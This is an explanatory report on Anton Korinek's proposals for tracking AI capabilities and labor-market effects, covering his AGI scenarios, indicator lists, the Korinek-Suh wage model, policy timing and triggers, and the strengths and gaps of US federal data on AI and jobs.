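# Anton Korinek's proposal for government monitoring of AI capabilities and labor markets

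## What did Korinek propose, and why?

Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who studies how advanced artificial intelligence would affect work, wages and public finances. Since 2023 he has argued that nobody can know whether or when AI will match human workers, so governments should prepare for several outcomes at once and watch for signs of which one is happening. These signs are what AI systems can do, how much money goes into them, how widely firms use them, and eventually what happens to productivity, jobs and wages. The proposal is spread across a Senate statement, a magazine article, a working paper and some later pieces. The monitoring part takes up little more than a paragraph in the first text that includes it.

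Korinek received his doctorate from Columbia University in 2007 and spent his early career studying financial crises. He told Sablik (2025), in *Anton Korinek*, an interview for the Richmond Fed's magazine, that the speed of progress in the early 2010s drew him to AI. Besides holding his chair at Virginia, he has been a visiting fellow at Brookings, a Washington think tank, and a research associate of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which publishes much of the new research in American economics as working papers. He also sat on the economic advisory council of the AI developer Anthropic. In March 2026 Anthropic announced that he was joining its economic research team, on leave from the university, to study how transformative AI could reshape economic activity. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.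 Anthropic has an interest in the subject because it sells AI systems and expects far more powerful ones soon. The core of Korinek's proposal dates from 2023 and 2024, before he took the job.

### Three scenarios in place of a forecast

Much of Korinek's argument depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any cognitive task a human can. His 2023 article *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, published in the magazine of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), traces the disagreement over AGI to two views of the human brain. In the first, there is no limit to how complex a task people can learn to do, so as machines take over simpler tasks, workers can always move to harder ones, as they have since the Industrial Revolution. In the second, the brain is a computing device with finite capacity, which limits how complex a task any human can perform. Once machines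 pass that limit, workers have no harder tasks to move to. History cannot show which view is right, because both are consistent with everything that happened before machines came near the limit.

Many economists argue that the economy has always created new jobs when old ones disappeared and will do so again. Korinek answered them in *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, his written statement to a US Senate forum on 1 November 2023. He argued that new jobs recombine abilities people already have, so a machine with all of those abilities could do the new jobs too. The argument is hard to fault if machines acquire every human ability, but it doesn't show that they will, and most sceptics disagree with him on that point.

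Korinek did not claim to know when AGI would arrive, and experts disagreed widely. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, had guessed in May 2023 that it might come within 5 to 20 years, while other researchers doubted that timeline. Korinek therefore recommended scenario planning, which means preparing policy for several possible futures instead of only the most likely one, much as an investor spreads bets under uncertainty. A government would check how its tax system, safety net and financial regulation would hold up in each of the three futures he described, and repair what fails.

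In Korinek's first scenario, business as usual, AI behaves like the steam engine or electricity. It automates some tasks, raises productivity and creates new jobs, better on average, for the people it displaces. In the second, his baseline, AI improves steadily and reaches AGI in 20 years. In the third, the aggressive scenario, AGI arrives within five years of late 2023, or by the end of 2028. White-collar work would then be automated sooner than manual work, because robots would still have to catch up with software.

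Korinek gave each scenario a probability of at least 10 percent and added that he was highly uncertain. He therefore considered none of them remote enough to ignore, which may be sufficient reason for a planner to consider all three. These minimums leave 70 percent unassigned, so they do not rank the scenarios, and the word "baseline" does not mean that he thought AGI in 20 years the most likely. The scenarios also do not cover every possibility. AGI after ten years, for example, falls between the second and the third.

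### What he asked the Senate for

The Senate statement ends with two recommendations. Korinek wanted, first, a commission on how different AI scenarios would affect the workforce. AI experts would lay out the scenarios, including several with AGI, and economists would work out the consequences. He gave the commission four jobs:

- to estimate what each scenario would do to workers and to the distribution of income;
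- to judge how well the existing safety net would protect people in each;
- to examine reforms of the safety net and the tax code, from unemployment insurance and Social Security to food assistance;
- to work out how to raise revenue if labor, the main source of taxable income, shrinks in importance.

Second, he wanted the Senate to instruct the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services to write an operational plan within 12 months for the reforms an AGI scenario might require. The plan would specify who is eligible for payments, how they would be paid (perhaps through Social Security), where the money would come from, and how benefits would adjust over time.

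Korinek came closest to proposing monitoring in the last item of his operational plan, which asked for benefits that scale with economic developments, productivity growth and "the pace of automation". The same statement proposed a "seed UBI", a tiny universal payment that would grow automatically in a transformative scenario. Both ideas need a measurement to trigger them. Somebody would have to publish a figure for the pace of automation that is reliable enough to determine federal spending, and Korinek did not say who would do this or how they would calculate it. He did not propose a monitoring agency, request new data or mention the Labor Department, which produces the official employment figures.

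### Two lists of indicators

Korinek proposed monitoring a month later, in the IMF article, where he advised policymakers to follow "leading indicators across multiple domains" to tell which scenario events most resemble. A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the outcome it is used to predict. He named four kinds. He also wanted policymakers to appoint teams of experts who would repeat the scenario exercise and keep revising the probabilities. His readers were finance ministries and central banks around the world, and the advice is general enough to suit any of them.

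He returned to the question in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, an NBER working paper from September 2024. Under the heading "Harbingers of AGI", the paper gives another list of four, with different entries.

| Subject | December 2023 list | September 2024 list | What movement would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Technological benchmarks | Research breakthroughs; product releases | AI can perform more of the tasks that make up human jobs |
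| Money | Investment in research, talent and chips | Financial markets: investment, share prices, interest rates | More resources are going into AI, and investors expect returns |
| Use | Adoption across sectors | Deployment across the economy | Firms find the systems useful in practice |
| Outcomes | Productivity and labor market trends | No entry | The economy itself is changing |

Benchmarks are standard sets of test problems, and in the 2023 article Korinek called them the most direct measure of how well AI performs the tasks of human work. Investment shows how much of society's resources is going into the technology. Adoption shows whether the systems are useful outside the laboratory, which a high test score cannot guarantee. Productivity and labor figures come last on his list of leading indicators, though he expected the effects to become visible there only "eventually".

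The 2024 paper divides AI capability into two parts, the first of which is research breakthroughs. Its example was a pair of Google DeepMind systems that had solved problems at the level of a silver medallist in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Korinek singled out one kind of breakthrough, the automation of AI research. If AI systems can build better AI systems with less and less human help, progress on every other measure may speed up as well. He could already point to an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a coding task 56 percent faster, and some of the people who use such tools are writing the next generation of AI.

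To judge new products, his second sign, Korinek looks at benchmark scores and tests each new system on his own research, an experience he thinks has no good substitute. He follows deployment just as informally, often learning what AI can do by looking over the shoulders of younger colleagues, though he grants that a complete picture requires data from every sector. This approach is sensible for a professor, but it would be difficult to turn into a statistical series.

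Korinek's main addition is to track financial markets. Investors who expect AGI are likely to put money into AI companies and bid up the shares of firms that stand to gain from it, and interest rates may rise if investors foresee faster growth. Unlike employment surveys, these prices are available daily and reflect investors' expectations about the future. Investors can be collectively wrong, however, and Korinek himself noted that markets are noisy and prone to booms and busts.

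Korinek's 2024 list omits jobs, wages and productivity, which were on his 2023 list. He gives no reason, but the two lists have different purposes. The 2023 list was meant to show which scenario the economy was in, which requires economic data. The 2024 list was meant to warn that AGI was near, and payroll figures would show that late, if at all. A reference to "Korinek's indicators" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the list.

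Neither list comes with thresholds, a timetable or weights. If adoption doubled in a year while wages stayed flat, for example, neither text would help a team of experts decide whether to raise the probability of the five-year scenario from 10 percent to 15 or to 40.

A much longer list followed in November 2024 in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024), a draft research agenda that Korinek wrote with Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto. Its seven families of indicators cover inputs (computing power, specialist labor, energy and raw materials), the capabilities of AI and robots, output, productivity, wages, job flows, financial markets, the rise of new industries, the distribution of income, and gaps between countries. Some entries are more exact than anything in Korinek's own lists. One is the elasticity of substitution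 between AI and human labor in different jobs, which measures how readily employers swap one for the other as their relative cost changes. Another is the split of national income between workers and owners of capital. Unlike the shorter texts, the draft also warns that no single reading on any one indicator would mark the arrival of transformative AI.

The draft is a research programme for economists to find out how well such measures capture what matters. In its successor, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) also set out a programme for economists. They organized the field into nine "Grand Challenges", including growth, income distribution, safety risks and the dynamics of the transition, and called for faster research on them.

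### Did he call for federal monitoring?

In December 2021, before any of the texts above appeared, Korinek proposed a federal agency to monitor AI, which he called the "AI Control Council", in the Brookings essay *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*. The Council would have the power to monitor AI development, decide which systems to oversee based on their size, computing power or reach, demand impact assessments, and run its own audits and experiments. It would not track employment or wages. Korinek wanted it to address the problem of controlling AI, because companies may fail to make their systems do what they want, or may succeed and harm everyone else. His main example was Facebook's pursuit of users' attention through its news feed at the expense of teenagers' mental health.

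Korinek returned to the theme in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), written with Markus Anderljung, a researcher on AI governance. They called for a new federal regulator, possibly inside the Commerce Department, with "visibility into frontier AI developments". Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time. The regulator would gather information through compulsory disclosure, monitoring, registration of models and protection for whistleblowers. Anderljung and Korinek were thus explicitly asking the government to track what the best AI can do. They wanted to protect the public from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, disinformation and systems that escape human control. They mention protecting workers once, in a list of further things to be done.

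His economic writing and interviews since then contain nothing like this. In a podcast in late 2024, Kraus asked him how the US government could help workers through the transition, and he suggested AI literacy, retraining and money for people changing jobs. When Sablik asked in September 2025 what policymakers should be doing, he again recommended scenario planning. They would prepare the plans and see how AI develops, and "then we can activate the right plan". This assumes that the government will notice when it is time to act.

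By 2026 Korinek was building measures himself. In *Transformative AI* (2026), a keynote at the Bank of England in June, he listed the first symptoms of an economic take-off as a large flow of resources into AI and rapid gains in its capabilities. He also presented work with Patrick McKelvey that estimates a separate GDP for all AI-related activity. The policy part of the talk covered taxes, interest rates and the steering of technology.

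*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which came out of Anthropic in September, is the fullest statement of the monitoring idea so far. Korinek and his coauthors replaced the three scenarios of 2023 with three new ones that run to 2030, called modest, substantial and extreme change. This time they attached no probabilities. Each scenario rests on quantities that someone could in principle measure, such as how many tasks AI can perform, how many firms have adopted it, how much it raises productivity in the work it affects, and how long people who lose their jobs search for new ones. Data on these, they wrote, "will tell us which scenario we are in". This is a clear improvement on the lists of 2023 and 2024, because a measurement now corresponds to a parameter value in a model. But in their introduction and conclusions, they don't assign anyone to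 collect the data.

Readers who summarize Korinek as urging federal agencies to track AI capabilities and real-time labor data therefore go further than these texts do. He has asked for government oversight of frontier AI on safety grounds, and has separately told policymakers in general to watch economic indicators. Combining the two is his readers' inference, though a reasonable one that he may well endorse.

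Other people have made the specific request about jobs. In September 2025, more than forty economists and policy experts, including Brynjolfsson, signed the *Letter to Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer* (2025), which urged the Labor Department to improve its surveys to detect AI's effects quickly. Korinek's name is not on the published list, but this proves little about his view. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization where he used to lead economics work, has drawn up options for a federal research hub on AI and the workforce. A footnote in GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* names him among economists who warn that large effects could come within a few years.

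### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 Korinek, Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, published a joint statement on AI and the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) counted more than 200 signatories on the first day, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Within the week the number had reached nearly 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. The signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, and included the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt.

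According to the text, AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. The risks include large-scale job losses, and the opportunities include big gains in living standards. The text therefore calls on economists, policymakers and technology company leaders to start at once to understand what such AI would do to the economy, and to set up the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it toward complementing people.

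The text names no indicator, survey, agency or budget. Axios attributed its broad support to its being "tight and vague", but the vagueness also drew criticism. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers were to act before they had any idea what they were doing, and was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. Better measurement would partly answer that objection, since it commits a government to less than any other part of preparation, but the organizers left it under the general heading of understanding. Korinek's own comment on the day took the opposite view from Cochrane's. Stanford Digital Economy Lab quoted him as saying that AI may give societies only a few years to adapt, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

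## Could the indicators show which future is coming in time to act?

In the fastest scenario, a government that waits for wage and job figures would probably learn which future is coming too late to act. Wages in that scenario collapse about two years before machines can do every task, and ordinary delays in collecting data and writing policy could use up those two years. Measures of AI's capabilities and of its adoption by firms should change sooner, but each leaves an important question open. Writing a plan in advance may save more time than producing statistics faster. These conclusions depend on an economic model that Korinek built with the economist Donghyun Suh.

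### How the model sets wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into tasks much smaller than those in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, producing speech and reading students' faces. Each task has a complexity *i*, which can stand for the amount of computation a machine needs to perform it. At this level of detail, new jobs only recombine existing tasks.

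Machines can do every task whose complexity is below the automation frontier, *I*, and none above it. The frontier rises exponentially with computing power, so *I* = *I*₀e^(*gt*), where *g* is its growth rate and *t* is time. Φ is the share of all tasks below the frontier. Korinek's two views of the brain correspond to two assumptions about the complexity of human tasks. If it has no maximum, some tasks always remain for people. If it has a maximum, the frontier eventually passes it, and machines can then do every task.

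Total output *Y* combines all the tasks:

*Y* = *A* [∫ *y*(*i*)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(*i*)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *y*(*i*) is the amount of each task that people and machines perform, *A* is overall productivity, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh set σ below 1, which makes the tasks depend on each other. For example, a factory that does plenty of assembly but no inspection sells very little.

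Wages depend on whether labor is scarce. Firms spread their capital *K*, meaning machines of every kind, over the tasks that machines can do, and spread their workers *L* over the rest. A worker earns more than a unit of capital as long as

*K*/*L* > Φ/(1 − Φ)

The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labor and with machines able to do 61 percent of tasks. With that much capital, labor would stop being scarce once machines could do 82 percent of tasks. Beyond that point, so few tasks need a human that firms assign some workers to tasks machines can also do, and the wage falls to what a unit of capital earns. Under the paper's parameter values, that is a little over a third of the starting wage.

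Before that point, automation raises wages by increasing productivity and lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Investment also raises wages, because additional machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. In one of their examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labor and the tasks depend on each other very strongly. Wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85 percent. A government monitoring wages in that economy would see them at their highest shortly before they collapsed.

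For tasks of unlimited complexity, the paper works out the long-run result of the race. Let *a* be the share of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year. Let *c* = (*A* − ρ − δ)/η be the rate at which capital can keep growing, where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the rate at which machines wear out, and η is how strongly households prefer steady consumption. With the paper's values *c* is 18 percent a year and σ is 0.5, which gives three outcomes:

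- If *a* is 9 percent or less, wages grow at *a*/(1 − σ), so faster automation means faster wage growth.
- If *a* is between 9 and 18 percent, wages grow at (*c* − *a*)/σ, so faster automation means slower wage growth.
- If *a* is above 18 percent, wages collapse and then stay flat.

Under these formulas, wage growth alone says little about the pace of automation. Wages could grow at 2 percent a year whether machines were taking over 1 percent of the remaining tasks annually or 17 percent, a rate close to the point of collapse. Output would grow by about 2 percent a year in the slow case and 18 percent in the fast one, so measuring it would distinguish the two.

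### Four cases

Korinek and Suh simulated the three scenarios from 2023 and added a fourth, the "bout of automation", in which AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks, perhaps most cognitive work. A long tail of tasks remains that machines cannot do or that society reserves for people, such as the work of judges or clergy.

| Case | When machines can do every task | Output and wages |
|---|---|---|
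| Business as usual | Never | Output grows about 2 percent a year; wages keep rising at a similar pace |
| Baseline AGI | Year 20 | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before year 20; output growth settles at 18 percent a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Year 5 | Wages collapse around year 3; fast growth begins sooner |
| Bout of automation | Never | Wages collapse early, then start growing again around year 9 |

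The dates of full automation are assumptions taken from Hinton's guess. The model's result is that wages collapse before automation is complete, because labor stops being scarce while some tasks still need people.

The model assumes that everyone who wants work finds it at the going wage, so it predicts falling pay but cannot predict unemployment. It also assumes that firms use a machine as soon as it can do a task and pays for itself, with no delay for retraining staff, changing contracts or winning customers' trust. Year 3 is therefore best read as an early date for the collapse.

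Even the business-as-usual scenario is less safe than it looks in the table. When Korinek and Suh added a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that earns 10 percent of income, wages in this scenario peaked after about 10 years, and labor was no longer scarce after 25. A decade of rising wages would therefore not rule out a later fall.

### Would wages really fall?

Noah Smith, who writes the economics newsletter Noahpinion, disputes that powerful AI must drive wages down. His *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by doing what they are least bad at, even if someone else is better at everything. Suppose a given amount of computing power can produce $1,000 an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 an hour as an engineer, it would produce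 $1,000 less in medicine. The human therefore keeps the medical job, even though the machine is five times as productive at it.

Korinek replied that comparative advantage shows only that both sides gain from trade, not how much each gains, and that the terms of trade could steadily worsen for workers. He pointed out that horses still have a comparative advantage over engines in some tasks, yet engines greatly reduced the economic value of horses.

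Smith largely accepts the point about horses. In 2026 he reposted his Noahpinion essay, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, with a clarification that he was describing a possibility. That possibility depends on something limiting AI but not people, such as a shortage of computing power. If AI and people compete for the same energy and land, people could lose. Smith and Korinek therefore disagree mainly about how scarce computing power will be. Smith thinks it may stay scarce, because chip factories keep getting more expensive and a richer society will find ever more valuable uses for AI. Korinek expects firms to keep making more chips, so that the computing power of a $60,000 chip will cost far less within a few years.

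The simulations cannot settle this, because Korinek and Suh assume that people and machines are equally good at every automated task, which leaves no comparative advantage among those tasks. A government could help settle it by tracking what it costs to have AI do an hour of a given job and comparing that with the hourly wage. In his Senate statement, Korinek argued that the pay of cognitive workers would tend to fall to the running cost of an AI system that can replace them. That cost already reflects whatever else the computing power could earn, so it also limits wages under Smith's reasoning. Neither of Korinek's two short lists of indicators includes this comparison.

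### What the indicators could tell apart

Wage data would separate the four cases slowly. Wages rise at first in both business as usual and baseline AGI, so policymakers could not tell from early figures whether a collapse was coming. Wages collapse early in both aggressive AGI and the bout of automation, and in the model policymakers could not tell from wages which of the two had happened until a recovery began around year 9. Workers would need much the same immediate relief in either case. The difference matters more for long-term decisions, such as what young people should study or whether to stop relying on taxes on labor.

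Capability measures change before wages do, because machines must be able to do a task before they can lower pay for it. But benchmarks measure what AI can do now, and the model's outcome also depends on the tasks AI can't do yet. Even if AI passes every existing test, there may be a long tail of harder tasks that nobody has thought to test.

Korinek also lists several reasons why people would keep jobs that machines could do. Much of the knowledge in a job exists only in practice, customers may distrust machines, and the law requires judges and company officers to be human. He expects most of these barriers to weaken over time, fastest where competition is strongest, so consultants and car workers may lose their jobs before government employees do. Figures for competitive industries would then give earlier warning than a national average.

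The IMF and the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, which Korinek heads at the University of Virginia, held a scenario exercise on this problem in December 2025. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) report in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts discussed two futures over a five-year horizon. In both, AI reaches the level of human experts within that time. In the baseline, regulation, job protection, weak infrastructure and public hostility slow its adoption. In "runaway diffusion", it spreads quickly through nearly every industry, and some firms operate with few or no employees.

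Capability tests would give the same readings in both futures, because the organizers assumed the same technology in each. Financial markets could mislead a government into thinking AGI was further away. In the slow-adoption scenario, investors lose confidence in 2027 because profits disappoint, although the technology keeps improving. The unemployment rate could also understate the damage. Participants expected young workers to be hit hardest in that scenario, and some people to give up looking for work, which removes them from the unemployment count.

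Participants therefore wanted governments to track adoption, exposed jobs and industry concentration in near real time. Barhoumi and colleagues add that better data on usage, tasks and investment would help distinguish gradual from rapid adoption. This is a reasonable conclusion about what to measure, but it came from structured group discussion, which produced no estimate of how early the two paths would diverge in real data.

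### How much time would a government have?

A simple timetable illustrates how the delays could reduce the time left to act. The delays for data and confirmation are invented. The collapse in year 3 and full automation in year 5 come from the aggressive case, and the twelve months for writing a plan come from Korinek's request to the Senate.

| Step | Slow data, no plan | Monthly data, no plan | Slow data, plan ready | Monthly data, plan ready |
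|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages start to fall | Year 3 | Year 3 | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| Figures arrive | 6 months later | 1 month later | 6 months later | 1 month later |
| Officials confirm the trend | After 6 more months | After 6 more months | After 6 more months | After 6 more months |
| Officials write a plan | 12 months | 12 months | Already done | Already done |
| Action starts | Year 5 | Year 4, month 7 | Year 4 | Year 3, month 7 |

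With slow data and no plan, action starts just as automation is complete. It starts five months earlier with monthly data and twelve months earlier with a finished plan. With both, it starts 17 months before full automation. This timetable doesn't include time for Congress to pass a law, so the real margin could be smaller.

Even with more frequent data, officials would still need confirmation, because a few bad months may only be noise or the start of a recession. But they can require less evidence for cheap steps than for expensive ones. A jump in capability or adoption in year 2 would be weak grounds for sending everyone money, but enough to start writing the plan. If the alarm proved false, the government would have lost little more than staff time.

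Waiting lets policymakers address the problems that actually appear, but it can also mean acting too late. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, point to the "China shock", the damage that Chinese imports did to some American workers and towns. Much of the policy debate came only after that harm had become entrenched. They add that if AI's gains go mainly to wealthy owners of capital, those owners may be powerful enough to block some reforms by the time the evidence is clear. They suggest starting small programs that could grow later, or passing laws that take effect automatically when an economic figure crosses a threshold.

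### Payments that adjust automatically

Korinek's seed UBI combines these two ideas, since it starts small and grows automatically. The first payments would serve mainly to build the system for identifying and paying people, which takes a long time. That system would also be useful in a recession or after a natural disaster. Korinek opposes a large universal income both today and in the historical scenario because the existing safety net helps people in need at lower cost.

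He names no amount. Dynan and colleagues estimate that $15,000 a year for each person would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defense and interest. By the same arithmetic, a seed payment of $10 a month would cost about $40 billion a year. A false alarm that triggered the full payment for six months would cost more than $2.5 trillion. Increasing the payment in steps as the evidence grew stronger would limit that loss.

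Ordinary recessions are the most obvious source of false alarms. A rule tied only to unemployment would raise payments in every downturn, even if AI didn't cause it. In a recession, output falls along with workers' incomes, but in the model's AGI cases, output growth rises sharply as wages collapse. A rule that required both falling wages and fast growth would therefore ignore most recessions, though it could respond late if AI displaced workers before raising output.

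An unemployment trigger could also miss the change it was meant to catch. In the Korinek and Suh model, it would never go off, because people keep working for much lower pay. It might also miss a slow decline. In the harshest scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, unemployment ends up 2 percentage points higher and labor force participation 4 points lower, but only after three decades of gradual change. Workers' share of national income would fall in both cases, so it is a better trigger. Dynan and colleagues propose a similar trigger for public purchases of company stock, which would begin once capital's share of income passed a set level.

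Automatic adjustment also helps in the "bout of automation" scenario. If payments rise when wages collapse and shrink when wages recover, officials do not have to decide in year 3 whether the collapse is permanent.

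## How well can US agencies see what AI is doing to jobs?

A payment tied to workers' share of national income could rely on figures the US government already publishes. An early warning needs much finer data. Federal agencies would notice a broad rise in unemployment within about a month, but they could easily miss a collapse in hiring for one small group, such as young programmers. The best current evidence on young workers in jobs like programming comes from a private payroll company.

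### Four federal sources

Two think-tank economists have reviewed the federal data. Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, argues that the necessary infrastructure exists but must be upgraded quickly. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, concludes that current sources cannot yet show whether AI is changing the labor market. Four of these sources matter most.

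| Source | What it covers | How often | Delay | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey (CPS) | Work, job search, occupation and pay in about 60,000 households | Monthly | A few weeks | No questions on AI; few people in any one occupation |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) | Whether firms use AI | Every two weeks | Under a month | How much they use it, and how many workers it affects |
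| Linked employer-employee records (LEHD) | Employers, earnings and job changes of most employees | Quarterly | 4 to 9 months | Occupation; independent contractors |
| O*NET | The tasks that make up each occupation | In stages | Years, for some jobs | Numbers of workers; actual use of AI |

The unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the Census Bureau run together. People count as unemployed if they had no job in the survey week and had looked for one in the past month.

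The survey is fairly precise at the national level. By BLS's published margins, a monthly change in the unemployment rate must be about 0.2 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 90 percent confidence level. That is about 340,000 people in a labor force of about 170 million. If AI put 100,000 people out of work in a month, BLS could not distinguish the change from sampling noise.

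The Current Population Survey (CPS) is close to useless for small groups because it reaches only roughly one household in 2,200. If 200,000 Americans aged 22 to 25 were programmers, the sample would include about 90 of them, even with a full response. With 5 percent of the group unemployed, the margin of error would be nearly 4 percentage points either way, and a later rise to 9 percent could go undetected. Pooling several months of answers narrows the margin but delays the results. The CPS also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first programming job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer.

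The Census Bureau asks firms about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). It sends each round to about 200,000 firms, and 10 to 15 percent reply. Goldschlag reports that the share using AI to produce goods and services rose from about 4 percent in late 2023 to 10 percent in September 2025. Two months later the bureau began asking about AI in "any business function", and the share jumped to 17 percent. An automatic rule tied to this series would have counted the effect of the new wording as a surge in adoption.

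The share of firms using AI is also a poor measure of the share of workers at such firms. According to Brookings' *Counting AI*, fewer than 6 percent of firms used AI regularly in 2018, but those firms employed 18 percent of workers. These figures come from the Annual Business Survey, a larger Census survey with more detailed questions. It does not include AI questions every year, and its results are about two years old when published.

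In the BTOS, more than 95 percent of firms reported no effect of AI on their employment, and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases. These answers probably miss some effects, because a manager who leaves a few graduate posts unfilled may not think of AI as the cause.

The linked records, called Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics (LEHD), start with wage reports that employers file with state unemployment insurance systems. The Census Bureau combines these reports so that researchers can follow a worker from a lost job to the next one and see how pay changed. The millions of records provide a large enough sample, but they list a worker's industry and not their occupation, so a bank's programmers and tellers are grouped together. Beech puts the delay in the data at four to six months, while Goldschlag puts it at about nine months for the public tables. Nine months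 is more than a third of the two years between the fall in wages and full automation in Korinek's fastest scenario.

O*NET, a Labor Department database, lists what people in each occupation do. Researchers use it to estimate "exposure", meaning how much of a job AI could in principle affect. In one common measure, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, a task counts fully if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need additional software to do that. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now has its own classification, set out in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026).

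High exposure to AI does not mean jobs will disappear. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* gives the example of radiologists, who are in short supply ten years after Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. Hospitals can now choose from hundreds of approved AI imaging products. Software can read a scan, but radiologists also check it against the patient's history, decide how urgent it is and sign the report.

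### What the data show in late 2026

National figures show a slow labor market but no collapse. Employers added 29,000 jobs in September and unemployment was 4.2 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers*.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, looks for AI's effects across the whole workforce. Its first report, summarized in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, measured how much the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the most exposed occupations should have shrunk as a share of employment, but the lab found broad stability. In its update of 14 October 2026, the lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, and still no clear link between AI's arrival and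 changes in the occupational mix, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, studied a narrower group with far more data. The payroll company ADP gave the three Stanford researchers monthly records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10 percent in the other three. If employment in the exposed jobs had kept pace, it would have reached 110 percent of its starting level instead of 89 percent, so the shortfall was 19 percent, up from 15 percent a year earlier.

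Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms cut young workers' jobs by hiring fewer people rather than dismissing more, and base pay hardly changed. A government that watched only wages, the warning sign in Korinek and Suh's model, would have missed the drop in hiring.

### Why the two studies can differ

The Yale and Stanford results are compatible, partly because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. An 11 percent fall in employment among these exposed young workers removes at most 0.6 percent of the sample's jobs over three and a half years. Such a change would hardly show in the national unemployment rate or the mix of occupations. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors also find no widespread displacement. Total employment in their sample grew by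 about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth.

ADP's sample also has a larger share of big firms and exposed occupations than the economy as a whole, so the Stanford researchers compared it with the American Community Survey, a large annual Census survey, for 2022 to 2024. In the ADP data, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 points behind the least exposed fifth. The gap in the Census survey was 2 points, which was not statistically different from zero.

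The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the Census survey shows young workers' employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers may explain part of this, or some young people may have found work at firms outside the ADP sample. The evidence of a decline is therefore fairly strong for white-collar industries, but the 19 percent figure should not be applied to the whole country.

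It is harder to say how much of the decline AI caused. In a version of the sample that goes back to 2018, the gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 points to 9 when the researchers account for how many people in each occupation have degrees. So half the effect might reflect some other problem for graduates, such as schooling lost in the pandemic. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, and if so, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

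Occupations exposed to AI had also boomed during the pandemic, then fallen back to about their earlier position by November 2022. A simple correction should have ended there, but the decline continued for more than three years. Interest rates explain little of it. Remote work remains a disputed alternative explanation. Other researchers used online job postings and career profiles and found that remote work predicts the fall in junior hiring better than AI does.

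Three other reports from the autumn of 2026 give a mixed picture:

- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. They used the CPS, so their result is better evidence against a sudden surge than against a modest rise.
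- *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, classified graduates by college major. Among the most exposed, employment soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. ADP's pay data would not show such a move if the new employer was outside the sample.
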